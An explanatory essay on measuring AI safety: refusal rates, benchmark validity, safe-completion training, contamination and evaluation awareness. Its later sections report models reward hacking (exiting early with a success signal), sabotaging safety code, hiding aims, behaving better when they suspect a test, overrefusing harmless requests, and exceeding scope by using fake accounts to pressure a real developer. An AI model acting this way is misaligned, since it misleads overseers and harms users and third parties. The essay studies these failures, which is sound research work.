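L / K > 3.4 × (1 − p) / p

If half the prompts are harmful, A is better when a harmful answer is more than 3.4 times as bad as a needless refusal. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful answer has to be about 3,400 times as bad. That ratio seems too high for a rude poem, but not for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic. When the possible harm is that severe, A's indiscriminate refusals could be the right choice, despite its J of 0.05.

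J also weights all harmful prompts equally, regardless of severity. Suppose 95 of 100 harmful prompts ask for insults and five ask for help with a deadly weapon. One model refuses every insult request but answers all five weapon requests. Another refuses all five weapon requests and 90 of the insult requests. Both refuse 95% of the harmful prompts, so if they treat harmless prompts alike, they have the same J. If answering a weapon request does 1,000 times as much harm as answering an insult request, the first model does 1,000 times as much harm as the second.

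Testers could weight each prompt by severity, but they would face the same problem as Facebook, which could not put a number on the impact of each view. They could avoid choosing exact weights by publishing a separate refusal rate for each level of severity.

### A test without harmless prompts

Some safety tests disguise harmful prompts to see whether a model still refuses them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 papers on such attacks and found only one that reported how often models refused harmless prompts in the same disguise. It then compared refusal rates for disguised harmful and harmless prompts on four small open-weight models, using 100 prompts of each kind on matching themes.

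| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harmful refused, disguised | Harmless refused, disguised | J, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

A test with only the disguised harmful prompts would rank Llama first, at 99%. But Llama refused the harmless prompts just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a prompt was harmful. Blanket refusal might be sensible here, since few people have an innocent reason to disguise a prompt. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that, but they argue that the usual score can't distinguish blanket refusal from recognizing harm.

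The usual score can also fail to show an improvement. Over successive stages of Tülu's safety training, the refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts fell from 99% to 94%, a drop small enough to be chance, while J rose from 0.20 to 0.46 because the model refused fewer harmless prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a judge model they had used to count successful attacks was detecting non-refusal instead, so they discarded all their figures for attack success. The judge marked 61–70% of answers to plain, harmless prompts as successful attacks, although those prompts contained no attack. On harmful prompts, the attack success rate it reported was within one percentage point of the share of prompts the tested model had not refused.

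Their separate refusal judge erred in the other direction. It counted an answer that merely repeated the prompt as a refusal, so a model could look cautious when it had only failed to respond properly. Of the 12 faults that Zhang and colleagues list in their own methods, six made models look safer than they were. They suspect this is typical, because a broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, and people have no reason to look for a fault when the result is reassuring.

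Refusals are at least easy to recognize in ordinary answers. When Al Hasan and Biswas gave the same answers to two judge models, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their rates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.36. For one model, the harmful-answer rates differed tenfold, 0.11% against 1.12%. The agreement on refusals is one reason to keep reporting them, but even perfect agreement would not make refusal rates a good measure of harm.

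### What needless refusals cost

Some needless refusals are only silly, but others treat people unfairly. When asked how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), a Llama 2 model declined to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might seem discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, nearly twice its average for harmless prompts in the same test.

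Refusals can be more disruptive when a model runs a chain of tasks by itself, because one refusal can stop the whole chain. A model that refuses 3% of harmless steps at random completes about 74% of ten-step projects, while one that refuses 33% completes about 2%. Real refusals cluster by task, so some projects will run without interruption and others will never finish. The Claude models in *RefusalBench* refused 10% of harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure, but 84% of those about designing enzymes.

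Even a justified refusal can be unhelpful. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rates the stock reply "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" as safe but gives it the lowest mark for relevance. The reply gives no reason and offers no safe alternative.

### From refusals to safe completions

Before changing its approach in 2025, OpenAI trained its models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could fail. The o3 model gave a detailed answer to a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. Its decision depended on the apparent intent, although the information was equally dangerous either way.

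Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One score, s, runs from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance with it. Another, h, rates how helpful the answer is, including any useful alternatives it offers. The reward in training is

r = h · s

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. For restricted topics, OpenAI also changed the basis of the safety score from whether the user seems to want instructions for a harmful act to whether the answer would make such an act materially easier.

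Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, which was trained with it, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. On a separate set of prompts about biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could do moderate or serious harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. Outside reviewers rated 90% of answers safe for the version trained with the new method, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. But the new version gave unsafe answers to malicious requests slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues think these failures were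 less severe, so the total harm could have been higher or lower.

The scoring partly explains the gain in helpfulness. OpenAI's automated graders by definition gave a bare refusal 1 out of 4, and gave a refusal with some safety advice 2. The smaller model's score on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, and much of that increase could come from more informative refusals. OpenAI also designed the method, wrote the policy and ran the tests, although the reviewers used their own judgement of what was safe.

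Only the training method differed between the two smaller models, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effects of targets than most figures on enforcement counts do. The comparison suggests that rewarding refusals was a worse way to get safe and helpful answers than rewarding those qualities directly. It doesn't establish a Goodhart effect, because Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether refusals had tracked harm more closely before OpenAI trained models to refuse.

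Safe completions also make refusal rates harder to interpret. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question begins with "Sorry", then recommends safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. A search for refusal phrases would count this answer as a refusal. If GPT-5 had left out the apology and given the same advice, the refusal rate would have fallen with no change in risk.

### What does a refusal prevent?

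A refusal prevents harm only if the person would have used the answer to do harm and can't get equivalent help elsewhere. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests, and 900 of the people who asked find the same information in a library or from another model. If one of the other 100 would have used it to do harm, the 1,000 refusals prevented one harmful act.

Other models are often a realistic alternative for someone whom Claude turns away. Weidener and colleagues sent their 15 plainly harmful prompts to each model five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once. These three are easy to try, but their answers may have been wrong or useless, since the test recorded only whether a model refused.

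There is still a good case for refusing some requests when the user's intent is unclear. Let q be the chance that the user would misuse an answer, and let a be the chance that such a user would get equivalent help elsewhere. With L and K as before, refusing has the lower expected cost if

q(1 − a)L > (1 − q)K

Suppose one user in 1,000 would misuse the answer, and the misuse would do 10,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If the information is unavailable elsewhere, the expected harm from answering is about 10 times that from refusing, so the model should refuse. If 95% of the people who would misuse the information could get it elsewhere, the expected harm from answering falls to about half that from refusing, and the model should answer.

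The developer rarely knows a, and wrongly answering can do far more harm than wrongly refusing. A researcher who gets a needless refusal can usually rephrase the question or ask a colleague, but nobody can undo an epidemic. The value of a also depends partly on what developers do. If each one answers because the others do, the information stays easy to get, but it would become harder to find if they all refused.

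However, this argument can justify refusing almost anything in biology, since any misuse could be catastrophic and no developer can rule it out. K isn't always small either, because the person asking may be working on a vaccine. The argument is therefore strongest for a few kinds of detailed help that are extremely dangerous and hard to find. Such requests are so rare that refusing all of them would barely change a model's overall refusal rate. Researchers need trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't to find out how much it adds to what people can already get.

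## Do safety benchmark scores track safety?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, auditors use them to advise on deployment, and the EU's AI Act requires standardised evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models. Many benchmarks count refusals, so they share the weaknesses of a refusal rate. They also have their own weaknesses, because one score depends on several separate choices.

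### From prompts to a score

HarmBench, a typical safety benchmark, uses 400 prompts on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment to test whether a model goes along with harmful requests. A judge model rates how harmful each answer is, and the average rating is the tested model's score.

Errors can enter at every step. The designers may not have settled what counts as harmful. Their prompts are a small sample of the requests people could make, and testing blunt requests reveals little about how a model handles subtle ones. The judge can also be wrong. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites research in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

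Even the arithmetic can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the precision and recall of the "unsafe" labels:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, so this model would score 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Youden's J would give the always-unsafe model a score of zero.

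Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that is accurate to the gram still has low construct validity for health. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them tests of capability. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often relied on disputed concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53% of all the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

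Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, even though many of the differences are small. If a model answers 90 of 100 prompts safely, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%, so another model that scores 93% may not be safer.

### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, averages the results of five benchmarks. Four of them, including HarmBench, could plausibly measure a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, to check whether such a tendency explains the results.

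They had to set aside three of the four benchmarks because of saturation, meaning that almost every model passes almost every prompt. Average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. A saturated test can still reveal an unusually weak model, but it can hardly distinguish between the others. Suppose one model would pass 93% of all possible prompts of this kind and another 95%. The first fails 40% more often, but if their answers are independent, a test would need about 2,200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Saturated benchmarks also add nearly the same amount to every model's average, so the remaining benchmarks largely determine the ranking.

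The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%, so the benchmark was not saturated. Two judge models had rated every answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the top rating. The resulting table of passes and failures covered 81 models on 398 prompts.

#### One tendency or several

The first test uses item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each exam question at the same time. In a common version, the chance that a model passes a prompt is

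P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of passing, and a model whose θ is two units higher has an 88% chance.

If HarmBench measures a single tendency, one value of θ per model should be enough to predict which prompts the model passes. Stewart and colleagues compared this single-value version with a version that gives each model three values: one for the 199 plain requests, one for the 99 requests set in a longer context, and one for the 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They fitted each version to 80% of the results and used it to predict the other 20%, then repeated this with four more random splits.

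The version with three values predicted better every time. Its log-loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best version with one value. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 77% and 72% for what actually happened.

The copyright prompts stood out most. Whether a model can recite a protected text depends mainly on whether it memorised the text in training, so a model can pass because it never learned the text. When Stewart and colleagues removed these prompts, separate values for the plain and contextual requests still predicted better than a single value, but only slightly. Log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278, which raised the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome by about one percentage point. Much of the evidence against a single score therefore seems to come from the copyright prompts.

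The effect on a comparison between models can still be large. Suppose one model refuses all 298 of the other harmful requests but reproduces all 100 copyrighted texts, while a second reproduces none of the texts but complies with 100 of the other requests. Both score 75%, though most people would consider the second far more dangerous.

#### The same score from different developers

The second test is for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups with the same overall ability perform differently on a question. Exam boards test for it to find questions that are unfair to one group. If HarmBench measures only a tendency to refuse, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same θ should be equally likely to pass any given prompt.

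Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found differences on 13 of the 398 prompts. When they matched models using separate scores for plain, contextual and copyright requests, only one prompt still differed. Most of the differences may therefore have arisen because the overall score mixes several behaviours. But the separate scores could also have absorbed real differences between the two companies.

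Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench's score, as HELM calculates it, does not measure a single attribute, and that readers should consider the behaviours separately. They did not test HarmBench's original scoring method, and they accept that a combined score can be good enough for ranking overall safety. But a combined score makes sense only if its weights do, and HarmBench has 100 prompts about copyright and 56 about chemical and biological harm, which few people would choose as weights for measuring harm.

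### Swapping the prompts and the scorers

To find out how much a score depends on the test rather than the model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell split five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies into their prompts and their scorers. A scorer is the judge model and the instructions it follows. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer and applied all 25 combinations to 13 openly available models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so all five scorers judged the same answers.

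The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises ethical concerns | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help that breaks a usage policy | About 29% |
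| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

A reader who saw only the first and last figures might think they came from two very different models. The scorers measure different things, so none is simply wrong, but all five results could be labeled "unsafe responses".

Across the whole experiment, a model's unsafe rate varied with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. These figures are not shares of the total variation. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

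*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 53 models. How closely two benchmarks' rankings agreed was better predicted by whether both used a judge model than by whether they claimed to measure the same thing. A safety score may therefore partly measure how well a model's style suits the judge.

The choice of prompts can also have a large effect. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an earlier finding that one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across benchmarks for over-refusal. The benchmarks may all be sound, since the harmless prompts in some look more suspicious than those in others. But a company's claim of a 13% over-refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the company names the benchmark.

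#### Where benchmarks agree

The rankings varied less than the scores. Gemma 2, a Google model, was always among the three safest of the 13, and two models that other developers had modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. Most of the movement was in the middle, where one model adapted for finance moved across nine places depending on the combination. Buyers are more likely to need help choosing between models in the middle than identifying one that never refuses.

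Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. They ranked the models in much the same order for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation for privacy was only 0.29. One prompt that divided the scorers asked how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers objected to any substantial explanation, while others objected only to usable instructions. Fraud is easier to recognize, so the benchmarks apply roughly the same standard of safety to fraud, but not to privacy.

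### What most benchmarks leave out

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks intended to help prevent or reduce harm from AI. They classified each by the risks it covers, how it measures them and how it connects its scores to the world. They describe their counts as indications of a trend rather than precise measurements.

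In about 68% of the benchmarks, the model receives one prompt and gives one answer. Real conversations can go on for hours. Someone might ask for a dangerous procedure in ten harmless-looking pieces, or a distressed teenager might reveal a plan to self-harm only after a long chat about school. A model could pass all the single-prompt tests and fail in both cases.

About 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Removal counts also leave out severity.

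The more basic problem is that hardly any of these scores have a known relationship with harm outside the test. Scientists calibrated thermometers against fixed points such as the freezing point of water, so 20°C means the same thing everywhere. Nobody has done the equivalent for most safety benchmarks. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, users may see half as much abuse, slightly less than before, or the same amount. An uncalibrated score can still track real harm, just as an unmarked thermometer still rises on a hot day, so Yu and colleagues go too far when they argue that such scores fail to do so. But we can't tell from the score how much harm a model does, or whether a five-point improvement is worth having.

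As a first step, they suggest combining benchmark results with data on what people ask:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

Suppose one in 100 requests to a model falls into a particular harmful category, and the model refuses 98% of them. It then answers about 20 requests from that category for every 100,000 requests it receives. In another harmful category, it refuses only 80%, but these requests make up one in 10,000, so it answers about two. The category with the higher refusal rate therefore produces ten times as many answers. These counts also don't measure whether the answers help anyone do harm.

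Yu and colleagues also tried a fuller version on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of answers. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates rest on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice, and nobody observed the harm itself. Still, they show why two models can look equally safe on a benchmark when one has far more opportunities to cause harm.

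### Safety scores that measure capability

A safety benchmark can also measure something other than safety, such as general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, examined whether safety scores rise as models become more capable. The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then correlated the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking by capability.

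| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for making weapons or hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 |

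Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model for commercial reasons, see its score on the TruthfulQA benchmark rise, and advertise the result as safety work.

An improvement in a safety score can be real even when the score correlates highly with capability. A model that knows more may well repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users. The objection is that the score doesn't show whether the company did anything for safety that it wouldn't have done anyway. The score can also distract from risks that grow with capability, such as the weapons knowledge that WMDP tests.

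Those models are now old, but later research supports the main point, with qualifications. Desai and colleagues analysed 48 benchmarks of capability and safety. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other tests with the same label, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

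Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label, including "refusal", often disagreed. The tests might be poor, but refusal and bias may also be broad concepts with several parts, and Desai and colleagues are careful not to blame the tests. Models that refused harmful prompts more often also clearly tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which is further evidence against Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that the two kinds of failure are independent.

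BBQ, a popular test of social bias, is a safety benchmark whose scores also depend on capability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The usual accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these causes, and Desai and colleagues found that it correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

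In tests of AI agents, by contrast, a model's safety score can fall because the model has become more capable. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task it completes. A model that tries to commit fraud but can't work the software counts as safe. If its developer then makes it better at using software, its safety score will fall, even though it was just as willing to commit fraud before.

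Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and safety. Among 21 models, those that did better on two tests of knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two of their safety benchmarks also disappeared with more models, as the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. Small samples of models can easily produce patterns like these by chance, so there is reason to be cautious about rankings based on a handful of well-known systems.

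### Training on the test and choosing the test

All these faults would exist even if no developer cared about its score, so they are evidence of poor validity rather than a Goodhart effect. But developers do care, and could weaken the link between scores and safety by training on the test prompts or publishing only favourable results.

Training on test items raises benchmark scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers mixed three copies of six capability benchmarks into a model's training data. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on clean data. Test items also get into training data outside experiments. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some publicly released models could reproduce complete test questions and their reference answers. When the researchers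 gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed.

Both results come from capability tests, and there is less evidence for safety benchmarks. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests refusals, said it was unclear whether contamination would become as serious a problem for safety benchmarks, and suggested keeping some prompts private. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that WildChat, a public dataset used for training, overlaps with the prompts in safety evaluations. Models can therefore encounter test prompts during training, but the overlap doesn't show how much this raises their scores. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one safety filter's accuracy was 91% on published prompts and 34% on newly written ones. The gap suggests overfitting,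 but it could also reflect the subtler style of the new prompts.

A convincing study would test models trained before and after the benchmark came out, using both the old prompts and new ones of equal difficulty. If only the later models did better on the old prompts than on the new ones, exposure to the test would be the likely cause. This could happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks and drop the others, so models gradually come to fit the test.

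Contamination also has a slightly different effect on safety benchmarks. A model learns almost nothing useful by memorising the answer to a mathematics problem, but training it to refuse 400 dangerous requests does make it refuse those 400. Its score on them then no longer shows how it treats the many other requests it could receive.

Choosing favourable tests is harder to detect, because outsiders see only what a developer publishes. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. Ren and colleagues had earlier criticised Google DeepMind for reporting as a safety result a part of BBQ that the test's creators included to check ordinary question answering. Both practices favour capable models. But developers may use BBQ because everyone else does, and neither finding shows that a company ran several tests and hid the bad results.

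In the crossed evaluation, a developer could have reported that either 45% or 12% of the same answers were unsafe, depending on which published scorer it chose. The AI Act and similar rules require evaluations but leave much of this choice to companies, so a company could comply fully and still pick the method that makes its model look safest.

### What a flawed benchmark can still find

A benchmark can find faults even without high construct validity. If a model gives working instructions for a poison, the developer has something to fix, even if the average score is meaningless. Yu and colleagues, who sharply criticize current practice, agree that benchmarks can reveal vulnerabilities. Someone still has to read each flagged answer, since the judge may have raised a false alarm.

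Benchmarks can also identify large differences between models. Every combination of prompts and scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell used to rank models placed the two models without refusals near the bottom. And some tests support each other. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between models' safety on AgentHarm and their resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks. With only 19 models, the true correlation could be much lower. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so we would hope to see a correlation if they measure it reasonably well.

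A good score is much weaker evidence than a bad one. Suppose a model passes all 400 prompts in a test. If the prompts are a random sample of some kind of request, we can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 400 requests of that kind, or 0.75%. A service that receives a million such requests could still give up to about 7,500 harmful answers. That limit holds only if the requests are like those in the test and the model doesn't behave differently when its input looks like a test.

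## Do good test results and flagged conversations mean less harm in use?

Most safety tests are short chats, but people now also give models long tasks that involve files, software and other tools. A model that behaves well in a chat may still behave badly during these longer tasks.

### Safety training that improved only the chat results

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, is a clear example. It is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task.

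The researchers started with a model that had not been through safety training and gave it information about several ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process, chosen because cheating was possible. In one of the tricks, the program exits with a success signal before any checks run.

The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims.

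The researchers then used chat-like prompts to give the model ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer. Afterward, the model did well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools.

This experiment comes closer to showing a Goodhart effect than the benchmark results do. Before the safety training, the model misbehaved in both settings, so a bad chat result was a fair sign that it would also misbehave in agentic work. Training on chats then removed the bad chat results but left much of the agentic misbehavior. But the researchers had deliberately taught the model to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary models.

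Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating during training, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. Inoculation prompting reduced the other misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that without this permission, a model comes to associate cheating with behaving badly in general. Someone who only counted how often the model cheated would have concluded that inoculation prompting had failed.

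Penalising visible signs of misconduct can also hide the signs and leave the conduct.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may use this ability to appear less capable or more cooperative than it is.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, t its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and d its rate in the others. The test then measures

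observed rate = w·t + (1 − w)·d

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs (w). It misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test (t) and 20% of the time when it doesn't (d). It will then misbehave in about 1.8% of test runs. If it suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, it will misbehave in about 19% of that work, more than ten times the rate in the test. If t and d are equal, suspicion doesn't change how often the model misbehaves, so it doesn't make the test result less reliable.

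The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model could have considered this possibility without believing it, and even believing it would not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

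One could look only at the runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, but few would be left. At 4%, a test of 500 runs would leave 20. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as about 14%. Those runs may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

#### How often, and with what effect

Anthropic has a judge model read reports on the tested model's internal activity and score how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. The judge connected that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the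 choice could be as harmless as mentioning that the task looks like a test.

The 96% and 43% figures need not contradict each other, since the first covers any consideration of a test and the second covers only awareness linked to a choice. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ask for such figures to be reported with explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

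Suspicion is also hard to count when a model doesn't write it down. A Mythos model has acted as if it suspected a test without any trace in its written reasoning, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes also correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to decide how to behave.

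To learn how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and see what happens. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the safety lab Apollo Research, described such experiments in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. If that holds generally, test results make models look safer than they are.

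#### A suspicion that made things worse

Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity challenge in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

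Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so the suspicion may have been more of an excuse than a belief. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

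XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in testing, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Better training would suggest less harm in real use, while awareness of the test would not, and the improved result is consistent with both explanations.

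### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. Its reasons include that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit any damage. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes.

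In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for the independent evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

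A model may therefore do little harm for reasons its safety scores don't measure. If it does little damage because it isn't capable enough, there is less reason to expect the same of each more capable model, even if every safety score stays the same.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

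### Searching the records for misbehaviour

Developers can also look for harm in records of what their models did. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three incidents. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

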